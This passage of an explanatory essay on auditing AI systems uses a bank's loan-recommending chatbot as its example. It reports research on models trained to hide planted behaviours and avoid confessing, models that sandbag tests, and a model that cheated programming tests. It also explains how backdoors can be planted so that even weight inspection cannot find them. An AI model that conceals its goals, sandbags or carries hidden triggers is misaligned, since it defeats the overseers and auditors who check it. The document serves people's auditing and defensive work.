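$$s(v)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[v\in S^{(n,t)}\big]$$

where $S^{(n,t)}$ is the set of $K$ tokens that increased most after the first $t$ tokens of text $n$, and the bracket counts 1 if $v$ is in that set and 0 if it isn't. "HomePlus" and "loan" come out on top. For real models, which often have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens, Kocher and colleagues suggest 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each, and $K=100$.

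Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens in models that had learned false facts about baking, and an agent using those tokens also earned higher grades. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio of training data tested, from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as false-fact text. The comparison covers only one small model and one subject. It also used the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder and colleagues had found to be the weaker version.

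A harder test used a model with 52 planted false beliefs about what earns high marks from AI reward models (programs that score answers during training). The model had then been trained to hide these beliefs. Without any targeted questions, Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of them. One token was "chocolate", which matched the belief that reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even when it is unsuitable. Kocher and colleagues could make that match because they had the list of beliefs. An auditor without the list would have to guess what "chocolate" meant and test the guess.

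The tokens the method finds also depend on the text it is run on. With multilingual text it found colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and with maths problems it found "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. For the loan assistant, the auditor should therefore run the method on conversations about borrowing as well as on web pages. Some of the tokens will be false leads. When Kocher and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the training data, the method often found pornographic words, possibly because the web text contained them.

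Diff Mining needs logits from both models, but not their weights. The contractor could run the auditor's texts through both models on its own computers and send back the logits, though the auditor would then have to check that the contractor had used the right models. Log probabilities for the whole vocabulary would work equally well, because converting logits to log probabilities shifts every token in a context by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking of the differences. Some commercial interfaces return only the few most likely tokens, which usually wouldn't be enough because a word like "HomePlus" may be far down the list. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit for poisoned fine-tuning whose first stage can work with the five most likely tokens, but the auditor has to start with a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one.

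The base model is harder to do without, because auditors have nothing to subtract if its developer has withdrawn it or never let anyone else run it. The two models must also split text into the same tokens.

### Comparing only the answers

An auditor with black-box access to both models can still compare what they write. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two methods on 1,000 real requests from chatbot users. In the simpler one, a language model notes how each pair of answers differs, software groups similar notes, and the language model summarises each group in a sentence. The other method passes both sets of answers through a separate reader model and uses a sparse autoencoder to break that model's activations down into "features", patterns that people can often name. It then looks for features that appear more often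 in one set.

Kempf and colleagues then checked the resulting descriptions on 500 new requests. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the simple one tended to describe general behaviour, while the feature-based one picked out small details. When the researchers compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the simple method found that the newer release used tables to organise information, while the feature-based method found more of the pipe and hyphen characters used to write tables. Both findings were correct, as the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

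This result is a good reason to try the method that needs fewer resources first, but it is weak evidence about the value of white-box access, because the feature-based method examined the internals of the reader model and not those of the two models being compared. Both methods also failed on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. The assumption hardly ever appeared in the model's answers, so comparing them could not have revealed it. Comparing answers to 1,000 general requests could likewise miss a change in how a model answers questions about loans, because the requests might not include any.

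Methods that look for features inside the audited models haven't clearly outperformed other methods either. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) trained a shared dictionary of features on a base model and its fine-tuned version. On ten test models, their method beat those based on sparse autoencoders but only matched one that didn't use them.

A feature found in the fine-tuned model may have existed before the fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, describes a way to address this by retraining the autoencoder in stages and keeping only the features that appear when it is retrained with both the fine-tuned model and the fine-tuning data. An auditor needs access to that data to use this method.

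### What AuditBench measured

The researchers who invented most of these methods also tested them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a common test for auditing tools. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour into models with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used two methods to train the models not to disclose it. An investigating agent, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

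The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. In this black-box tool, a helper model writes many openings and the audited model continues them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat.

The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their average effect depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model.

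| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of the white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples of answers that gave nothing away | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Examples of answers that gave nothing away | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
| Documents | The same, plus confessions as examples to avoid | Success fell by 3.5 points |
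| Conversations | The same, plus confessions as examples to avoid | Success fell by 3.8 points |

The 58.0% is also an average of very different results. The winning tool succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs in the two groups of models that had learned from documents. Since all four groups are the same size, its success rate on models that had learned from conversations works out at only about 31%. Asking for plain text probably works so well on the document-trained models because they learned the behaviour from plain text. The loan assistant learned from conversations, so the lower figure is more relevant to it.

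None of the five white-box tools tested in AuditBench compared a model with its base model. AuditBench shows that looking inside a single model is often unhelpful, but it doesn't test the Activation Difference Lens or Diff Mining.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, did use the base model. They trained hundreds of copies of it, each with a known behaviour, and then trained a single add-on to the weights that makes a copy describe its own behaviour. Anyone with white-box access can attach the add-on to another model fine-tuned from the same base. On AuditBench it reached 59%, against 53% for the next-best tool they compared. That lead is uncertain, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool. With the add-on, the model with 52 false beliefs revealed 16 of them, compared with two when the researchers simply asked. Even with the add-on,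 the model never stated the purpose behind them, which was to please reward models.

### Why evidence doesn't always reach the conclusion

Some AuditBench tools produced good evidence that didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to three problems.

Agents often ignore useful tools or use them badly. In two-thirds of the runs where plain-text completion was available, the agent never tried it. Automating the work, as the helper model did, largely solves this problem.

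A tool can also distract the agent using it. Agents that read summaries of conversations from a general-purpose auditing program questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only chat, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. Steering a model towards honesty was worse. Steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated, and the success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

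Finally, the agent has to come up with the right explanation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

A stronger agent or an experienced person would probably do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, but an auditor who sees "HomePlus" at the top of a Diff Mining list still has to work out why it is there. The model might favour the HomePlus loan, or the name might only appear often in honest training examples. To find out, the auditor has to write questions that the model would answer differently if it favoured the loan, such as ones where HomePlus is clearly the worse deal, and put them to the model before and after fine-tuning.

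### The sandbagging game

The AuditBench agent knew that every model had a hidden behavior. A real auditor doesn't know this, and can do harm by wrongly accusing a benign model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), published by the UK AI Security Institute in December, describes a test that included benign models. One team prepared five models for another team to examine. Two of the models sandbagged (hid abilities during tests) by performing like a weaker model unless a secret condition was met. The other three were benign, though two of these had odd habits meant to attract suspicion.

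The auditing team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to detect deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three benign models was sandbagging, and it recommended only one model for deployment, which was a sandbagger.

The team then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer sharply improved one sandbagger's scores, which let the team identify it. The team also correctly judged one model to be benign, but changed its mind about the sandbagger it had caught earlier, so it ended up classifying only two of the five models correctly. Later analysis showed that this kind of training restored the full abilities of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved benign models as well, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

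The rules barred the auditing team from working out which original models the five came from, because comparing scores with the originals would have made the game easier. The auditor of the loan assistant may be able to make that comparison. If the base model can work out the total cost of a rival's loan and the fine-tuned model can't, the auditor has a clear lead but not proof, since ordinary fine-tuning can damage abilities too. Two of the benign models in the game had lost about ten percentage points on one task.

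The score comes from one auditing team and very few models, so it doesn't give a reliable error rate. Shenoy and colleagues later tried their add-on on the two sandbagging models, and 33.0% of its answers described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of its answers about similar models that weren't sandbagging. One such answer would therefore be weak evidence of sandbagging.

### How much the internals add

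Some of this evidence suggests that an audit for hidden behaviour needs white-box access. The Activation Difference Lens more than doubled an agent's success, and comparing answers didn't reveal the assumption about users' sex. In the exercise with a planted objective, which used the model with the 52 false beliefs, only the teams with the weights succeeded. But those teams also had the training data, so the exercise can't show how much the weights contributed.

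In AuditBench, however, the best black-box tool beat every white-box tool. A white-box tool can also get credit for something that a simple question would have revealed. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder and describe an experiment designed to remove it. They trained 720 small models to follow a hidden rule when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given its age and colour. Some learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of a tool, and had to predict the rest.

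When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they gave false explanations or none, tools that measure how much each input affects the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and a method for tracing circuits gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add:

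$$0\;\le\;\text{gain in accuracy}\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

The term under the root measures how much the tool's output $W$ reveals about the model's decision $Y$ on a new case $X$, beyond what the auditor already knows from past decisions $D$ and the model's explanation $V$. If $V$ already gives the model's rule fully and truthfully, both this term and the gain are zero.

White-box tools therefore matter most when a model conceals what it does, but AuditBench found them least helpful on the models trained most strongly not to confess. That is discouraging for auditors who hope to detect concealment by looking inside a single model. Also having the base model seems to help more. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested activation oracles and the logit lens with and without a reference model, and both generally worked better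 with one. For the loan assistant, I would prioritize requesting the base model and both models' logits over the weights.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Nearly all of these results come from test models with deliberately planted behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues examined how much the planting method matters. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of bringing up submarines. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to detect the quirks with four white-box tools.

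Results varied widely between training methods, and a method that made one quirk easy to detect might make another hard. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers worked them into the model's normal training, which is probably closer to how unwanted behaviour arises by accident, than when they added them afterwards. They were harder still to detect in models trained to imitate another quirky model's answers, where activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly.

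Mixing in ordinary data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to detect in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. This conflicts with what Minder and colleagues found, so an auditor can't tell in advance whether mixed training data will hide a slant.

Unrealistic test models can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting a behaviour often damages a model's other abilities. One published set of test models reached only 85.7% of the base model's score on general conversation. When the researchers retrained those models more gently, the logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most ability.

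The loan assistant may resemble these test models more than a general-purpose chatbot does, because its fine-tuning was also narrow and came last. But slanted examples would make up only a small part of its narrow dataset, whereas most test models are trained mainly to show the planted behaviour. The auditor can check whether a tool is sensitive enough by fine-tuning two more copies of the base model, one on fair loan conversations and the other on the same conversations with a few slanted ones added. If the tool can't distinguish these two models, its failure to find a slant in the real assistant is very weak evidence that there is none.

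Some evidence comes from behaviours that nobody planted. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small fraction of its adjustable weights change. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up more easily. One Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run, though the researchers' test questions showed no sign of this. When only 5% of the adjustable weights could change, training brought the behaviour to 64% of the level it reached when all of them could. For two behaviours the model wasn't known to have, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from their base model, but Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other tools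 in a realistic audit.

To use this method on the loan assistant, the auditor would write a few hundred answers that blatantly promote the bank's loan, then train both the assistant's model and the base model on them. The assistant's model might learn faster than the base model simply because it has seen so many loan conversations. The auditor should therefore repeat the test with answers that promote a rival's loan just as blatantly, and check whether the assistant's model learns faster by the same margin.

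## Finding the cause and stating how sure the auditor is

After these examinations, the auditor of the loan assistant suspects two main causes besides the system prompt: an index that covers rivals' loans poorly, and fine-tuning that may have taught the model to prefer the bank's loans. Testing each cause alone can show that it has an effect, but the auditor has to vary both in the same experiment to learn whether they make each other worse.

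### A two-by-two experiment

The auditor builds a neutral index, with equally complete and current documents on every lender, and gets the base model from its developer. Combining the base and fine-tuned models with the original and neutral indexes gives four versions of the assistant. The auditor randomly assigns 1,000 of 4,000 different loan questions to each version and keeps the system prompt, re-ranker and sampling settings the same. The table shows the share of answers that recommend the bank's own loan, using invented figures.

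| | Neutral index | Live index |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 52% |
| Fine-tuned model | 45% | 62% |

Customers use the version with the fine-tuned model and the live index, and its 62% matches the consumer group's original count of 620 in 1,000. Not all of the 40% is favouritism, because the bank's loan is sometimes the best deal. The system prompt may also push all four figures up.

Starting from 40%, the live index alone adds 12 percentage points and fine-tuning alone adds 5. If the two effects simply added up, the full system would recommend the bank's loan 57% of the time. It does so 62% of the time, and the extra 5 points are the interaction:

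$$(62-45)-(52-40)=17-12=5$$

All four percentages contain sampling error, and the interaction combines the errors of all four. Its 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.40\times0.60+0.52\times0.48+0.45\times0.55+0.62\times0.38}{1{,}000}}\approx 0.061$$

or about 6 points. The true interaction could be anywhere from −1 to +11 points, so the auditor can't claim that the index and the fine-tuning reinforce each other, or that they don't. For an 80% chance of detecting a real interaction of 5 points, the auditor would need about 3,050 questions per version, or more than 12,000 in all.

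The evidence against the index is much stronger. Switching from the neutral index to the live one adds 12 points with the base model and 17 with the fine-tuned one, each with a margin of error of about 4.3 points. Since the auditor changed nothing else and assigned the questions at random, the documents must have caused most or all of the increase. Fine-tuning adds 5 points with the neutral index, barely more than the margin, and 10 with the live one. Its average effect is 7.5 points, give or take 3.1, so it probably contributes too.

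The bank and its contractor could still disagree about how much the fine-tuning contributes. The contractor can say that it adds only 5 points, while the bank can say that removing it from the live system would take away 10. Both figures are correct, because the effect of the fine-tuning depends on whether the bank has already fixed the index. The report should give both.

The size of the interaction also depends on whether the auditor uses an additive or a multiplicative scale. With the base model, the live index raises the rate from 40% to 52%, a factor of 1.3. The same factor would raise the fine-tuned model's rate from 45% to 58.5%, which leaves 3.5 points unexplained instead of the 5 left on the additive scale. An auditor should choose the scale before seeing the results.

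The experiment's weak spot is the neutral index, which the auditor wrote. If it describes rivals' loans more attractively than the bank's, the live index will look more skewed than it is, so the bank should be able to check the neutral documents before the test. The experiment also can't show why the live index is skewed. Someone may have left out the rivals' leaflets deliberately or just not got round to loading them.

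### Five conclusions that need different evidence

In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest that policymakers reading AI test results ask what the claim is, what the testers tested, and whether the two match. The auditor's experiment tested whether changing the index and the model changes the recommendations, which is a much narrower claim than a headline such as "Bank rigged its chatbot".

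An audit report might draw any of five conclusions about the loan assistant, and evidence for one can be nearly worthless for another.

| Conclusion | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant favours the bank's loan | Answers to a fair sample of questions, checked against the cheapest suitable loan | A few striking screenshots |
| The index contributes | An experiment that changes the index and nothing else | A list showing that the index has few rival documents |
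| The bank knew | Dated test reports, emails or complaints that reached someone responsible | The fault was easy to find |
| The bank intended it | An instruction or decision that states the aim | The bank made money from it |
| The assistant does not favour the bank's loan | A large sample with few or no failures, judged by a method known to catch them | Nobody has noticed a problem |

Harm can occur without intent. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) cites a study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which an advertising system showed a job advertisement to fewer women because it was minimising costs. Conversely, a line in the system prompt telling the assistant to push the bank's loan would be evidence of intent even if an ablation showed that the line had no effect.

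The evidence of what the bank knew is in documents and people's memories, so more access to the model won't reveal it. A contractor who slanted the training examples on purpose could produce the same weights as one who carelessly reused sales calls. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) says the law may require interviews as part of an external audit.

The case for intent depends heavily on when a company learned of a problem and when it acted. Suppose an engineer at the bank reported in January that the index was missing most rival loans, and a manager closed the report without acting. The bank then knew about the gap in January, though perhaps not about its effect on customers. If a February test showed the manager that the gap was steering customers to more expensive loans, and the bank still didn't fix the index until August, the case for intent would be much stronger.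 There could still be an innocent explanation, such as a staff shortage, and the auditor should ask about it.

### What finding nothing is worth

Suppose the bank repairs the assistant, and the auditor checks 3,000 randomly chosen answers without finding one that recommends the bank's loan over a cheaper one. The true failure rate, $p$, may still be above zero. The largest rate that would give a clean sample at least 5% of the time satisfies

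$$(1-p)^{3{,}000}=0.05$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.001. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. (A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of cases.) If the assistant answers 100,000 loan questions a month, as in the earlier example, up to about 100 customers a month could still be getting bad recommendations.

The limit also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor notices only 80% of them, 3,000 answers with no noticed failures count as about 2,400, and the limit rises to 0.125%.

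More importantly, it applies only to cases drawn in the same way. If all 3,000 answers came from the bank's website in September, the auditor cannot use them to put a limit on the failure rate in the phone app or after an update in October. *The limits of black box evaluations* describes an extreme hypothetical in which a model recognises the questions in a test set and sends them to a separate component that gives the expected answers. The tester then cannot infer anything about other questions from the results without further assumptions. Sampling real customers' past conversations avoids much of this problem, because the assistant was answering customers rather than test questions.

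Nobody wants to read 100,000 answers, so an auditor may use a program to flag suspicious ones. Imagine a detector with 80% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 80% of the slanted answers, and 90% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes 90% of the fair ones. If 5% of answers are slanted, the share of its alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.80\times0.05}{0.80\times0.05+0.10\times0.95}=\frac{0.040}{0.135}\approx 0.30$$

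If 50 of 1,000 answers are slanted, a detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity catches 40 of them but also flags 95 of the 950 fair ones. About 70% of its alarms are therefore false, even though those rates sound quite good. The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common slanted answers are. With the same detector, about 72% of alarms would be correct if 24% of answers were slanted, but only about 4% if 0.5% were.

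An auditor who reported that 13.5% of the answers were slanted, because the detector flagged that many, would overstate the problem nearly threefold. Someone who knows the detector's error rates can correct for them:

$$\frac{0.135-0.10}{0.80-0.10}=0.05$$

For the loan assistant, the auditor could read the 135 flagged answers and discard the false alarms. False alarms are harder to rule out when the detector looks for something a person can't check by reading, such as whether a model is hiding an ability. The team in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game was over 90% confident in three accusations that were all false.

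### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

An auditor also can't always rule out a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone who trains a model can sometimes plant a backdoor that outsiders can't detect, even with the weights and the training data.

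In their opening example, a bank pays a company called Snoogle to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's test data, but Snoogle has kept a secret key. With the key, it can find a tiny change to any rejected application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that makes the classifier approve it. Snoogle could sell this service to applicants.

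To define "undetectable", they compare the honestly trained classifier $h$ with the backdoored one, $\tilde h$. Let $D$ be any test that inspects a classifier and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every $D$ that runs in a feasible time,

$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\big|\ \text{is negligible}$$

In other words, the test raises the alarm about equally often whether or not there is a backdoor. The paper has two versions of the result:

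- **Black-box.** A trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier by using digital signatures, the technique that lets a computer verify who sent a message. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and the backdoored classifier differ. This version protects the backdoor only from auditors who can't look inside.
- **White-box.** The backdoor stays hidden even from an auditor who has the complete network and its training data. The trainer runs the agreed training method honestly on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses.

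The white-box proofs cover two particular methods of training simple neural networks on random features. They also assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. One proof relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie some modern encryption. The other relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random network. Neither proof would hold against an auditor with unlimited computing power.

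Under these assumptions, the theorem rules out a general test that reads the weights and reliably certifies that such a network has no backdoor. The proof covers every efficient test, including tests not yet invented, so a better interpretability tool wouldn't help. The theorem also rules out some certificates of robustness. Even if a training method produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool, a dishonest trainer might be able to produce one that looks the same but can be fooled by a small change to any input.

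The theorem doesn't show that every backdoor is undetectable, and it doesn't cover chatbots as companies normally train them. The 2022 white-box constructions have only one hidden layer, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) has since proved a similar result for a class of deep networks. The theorem also doesn't make the favouritism in this example undetectable. The favouritism appears in 62% of ordinary answers rather than only after a rare trigger, so a consumer group can measure it without any access to the weights. The theorem mainly affects the fifth conclusion. After inspecting the weights, an auditor can report finding no trigger, but shouldn't report that there isn't one.

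Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reports a more encouraging result for auditors about the more common kind of backdoor, which an attacker installs by adding bad examples to the training data. If the model gets the secret rule for recognising a trigger only through the labels on those examples, then the training process has learned the rule from examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same process to learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way.

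Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was as hard as a cryptographic problem.

This doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker hides the secret in the random numbers instead of the labels. The method requires labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor who doesn't know whether a trigger exists is unlikely to have. Kaneko suggests getting them from adversarial testing or from investigating an incident. The method is therefore more useful for working out the extent of a known backdoor than for showing that a model has none.

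Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways to make a backdoor harmless without finding it.

1. **Verify the training.** The trainer proves that it ran the agreed method correctly, using random numbers that it didn't choose alone. This is expensive, and it works only if the customer can specify the method. A bank that hires a contractor for its expertise probably can't.
2. **Train the model further.** This may damage a backdoor, but they show that their signature-based backdoors can survive it.
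3. **Add random noise to each input.** The noise can disrupt a trigger that depends on tiny changes. But the defender has to know roughly how large the changes are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it.

Kaneko also cites 2025 work by Goldwasser and others on removing backdoors without detecting them. For the loan assistant, the most practical precaution is probably to repeat the contractor's fine-tuning with random numbers that the auditor supplies and deploy the new copy. That would remove a backdoor that depended on the contractor's random numbers, but not one in the training examples or the base model.

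### What the report has to disclose

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026), published after the leading AI companies had promised to let evaluators in, discusses how to make the results useful. Its title is a good warning for readers of audit reports. A statement that the auditors had full access to the weights shows only that they could examine them. Readers also need to know what the auditors did with that access, what they found, and how likely their methods were to find a problem if there was one.

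Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because companies seldom make structured safety claims that somebody could clearly verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) responds to the first problem by proposing public assessments that verify or falsify a developer's stated claims. A claim about the price of a loan is much easier to check than one about a model's hidden goals, so the loan auditor has less excuse for a vague report.

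*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard list of what auditors should disclose. An audit card covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, auditors have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The card can be a separate document or part of the main report, and auditors can redact sensitive details.

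Staufer and colleagues then checked 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside organisations. Only seven specified the auditors' access and resources, and only three gave any details about the evaluators' selection, conflicts of interest or contracts. None stated what would make its findings out of date. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies the team examined, only two called for disclosure of access and resources. The team scored how much each report disclosed, not how good the evaluation was, so a report with a poor score may describe careful work, though its readers could not easily tell.

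An invented disclosure for the loan assistant could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Access obtained | All prompt versions since January; a frozen copy of the index; retrieval logs for March; logits from the base and fine-tuned models |
| Access refused | The contractor's raw data before filtering; staff emails |
| Version | Model, prompt and re-ranker versions by name and hash; index as of 31 March |
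| Methods | 4,000 random loan questions in a two-by-two experiment; the auditor set the analysis and the 5% limit in advance |
| Redactions | The bank removed two suppliers' names, which doesn't affect any conclusion |
| Alternative explanations | Tested: poorly scanned rival leaflets. Not tested: a preference that the base model already had |
| Expiry | Any change of model, prompt or re-ranker; a change to more than 5% of the index; otherwise six months |

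Any refused access recorded in the report limits the conclusions the auditor can draw. For example, the auditor needs the emails to establish what the bank knew, and the raw data to establish whether the contractor's filter removed recommendations of rivals. The report should also give alternative explanations more space than they usually get, because a reader who thinks of one needs to know whether the auditor tested it. It should state how much its findings rely on what the bank told the auditor, which is what the assurance levels measure.

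The summary can then give each finding its own degree of confidence:

> The documents in the index raise the share of answers that recommend the bank's loan (high confidence). Fine-tuning raises it too, probably by less (moderate confidence). We could not determine whether the two reinforce each other. We did not see staff emails and draw no conclusion about what the bank knew or intended.

### When a finding expires

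A law may treat an audit as valid for a fixed period. New York City, for example, requires employers that use AI in hiring to have an independent bias audit, which is valid for up to a year. Facchini tested whether an audit's result lasts that long when another company controls the model.

Facchini asked language models to act as venture capital investors. The models read a startup's pitch and its founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each study, Facchini kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's name and university to suggest a different gender, origin or education. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, sending 248,400 requests in total.

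A year after the first round, two of the four models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same route. The fourth still had the same name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. It still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. The retired models' successors also favoured elite universities, by different amounts. In one case the bias had moved from how much the model invested to whether it invested.

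Every model favoured elite universities in every round, but the size of the gap was much less stable. An auditor who had reported only the preference would therefore still have been right a year later, while one who had certified that the gap was below some limit might not have been. Only one model here provides evidence that a model can change under the same name, although the hourly tracking study by Chauvin and colleagues found many suspected changes of that kind.

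Customers can't count on being warned of model changes. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice, in documents they can edit at any time. In the two cases Facchini could check, the provider gave less notice than it had promised. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, instead of on a fixed date, and wants every response labelled with the exact version that produced it.

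*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) distinguishes historical measurements from claims about the present. In the 40 records it examined, the newest model named was typically about nine months old when the record appeared. That doesn't make the results wrong, since even a 500-day-old study can still be the best account of what happened at the time. But a benchmark may already mislead after only 20 days if it doesn't identify exactly which product was tested.

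The same is true of the findings about the loan assistant. "In March, the assistant recommended the bank's loan in 62% of answers" doesn't expire, and neither does evidence that a manager knew about the problem in January. "The assistant favours the bank's loan" is a claim about the present, and each part of it depends on different components:

- If the bank loads full documents on rivals' loans, the finding about the index no longer describes the live system. The finding about fine-tuning probably still holds, but its size may change, since fine-tuning added 5 points with the neutral index and 10 with the live one.
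- If the contractor fine-tunes a newer base model on the same examples, the preference may well return, but the auditor has to measure it again.
- If the bank edits the system prompt, all four percentages in the experiment are out of date, because the auditor measured them with the old prompt.

A finding that a behaviour is absent is the easiest to invalidate, because a change to any component could introduce the behaviour. The upper limit of 0.1% on the behaviour's rate, based on 3,000 clean answers, applies only to the version that gave those answers.

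A bank that updates its index every day can't commission an audit every day. It could rerun 1,000 of the questions after each significant change. This would usually reveal a shift of more than about six percentage points but could easily miss a smaller one. For the most advanced AI companies, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. For a loan chatbot, a short retest after each significant change and a full audit once a year might be enough, if the bank must tell the auditor about the changes.
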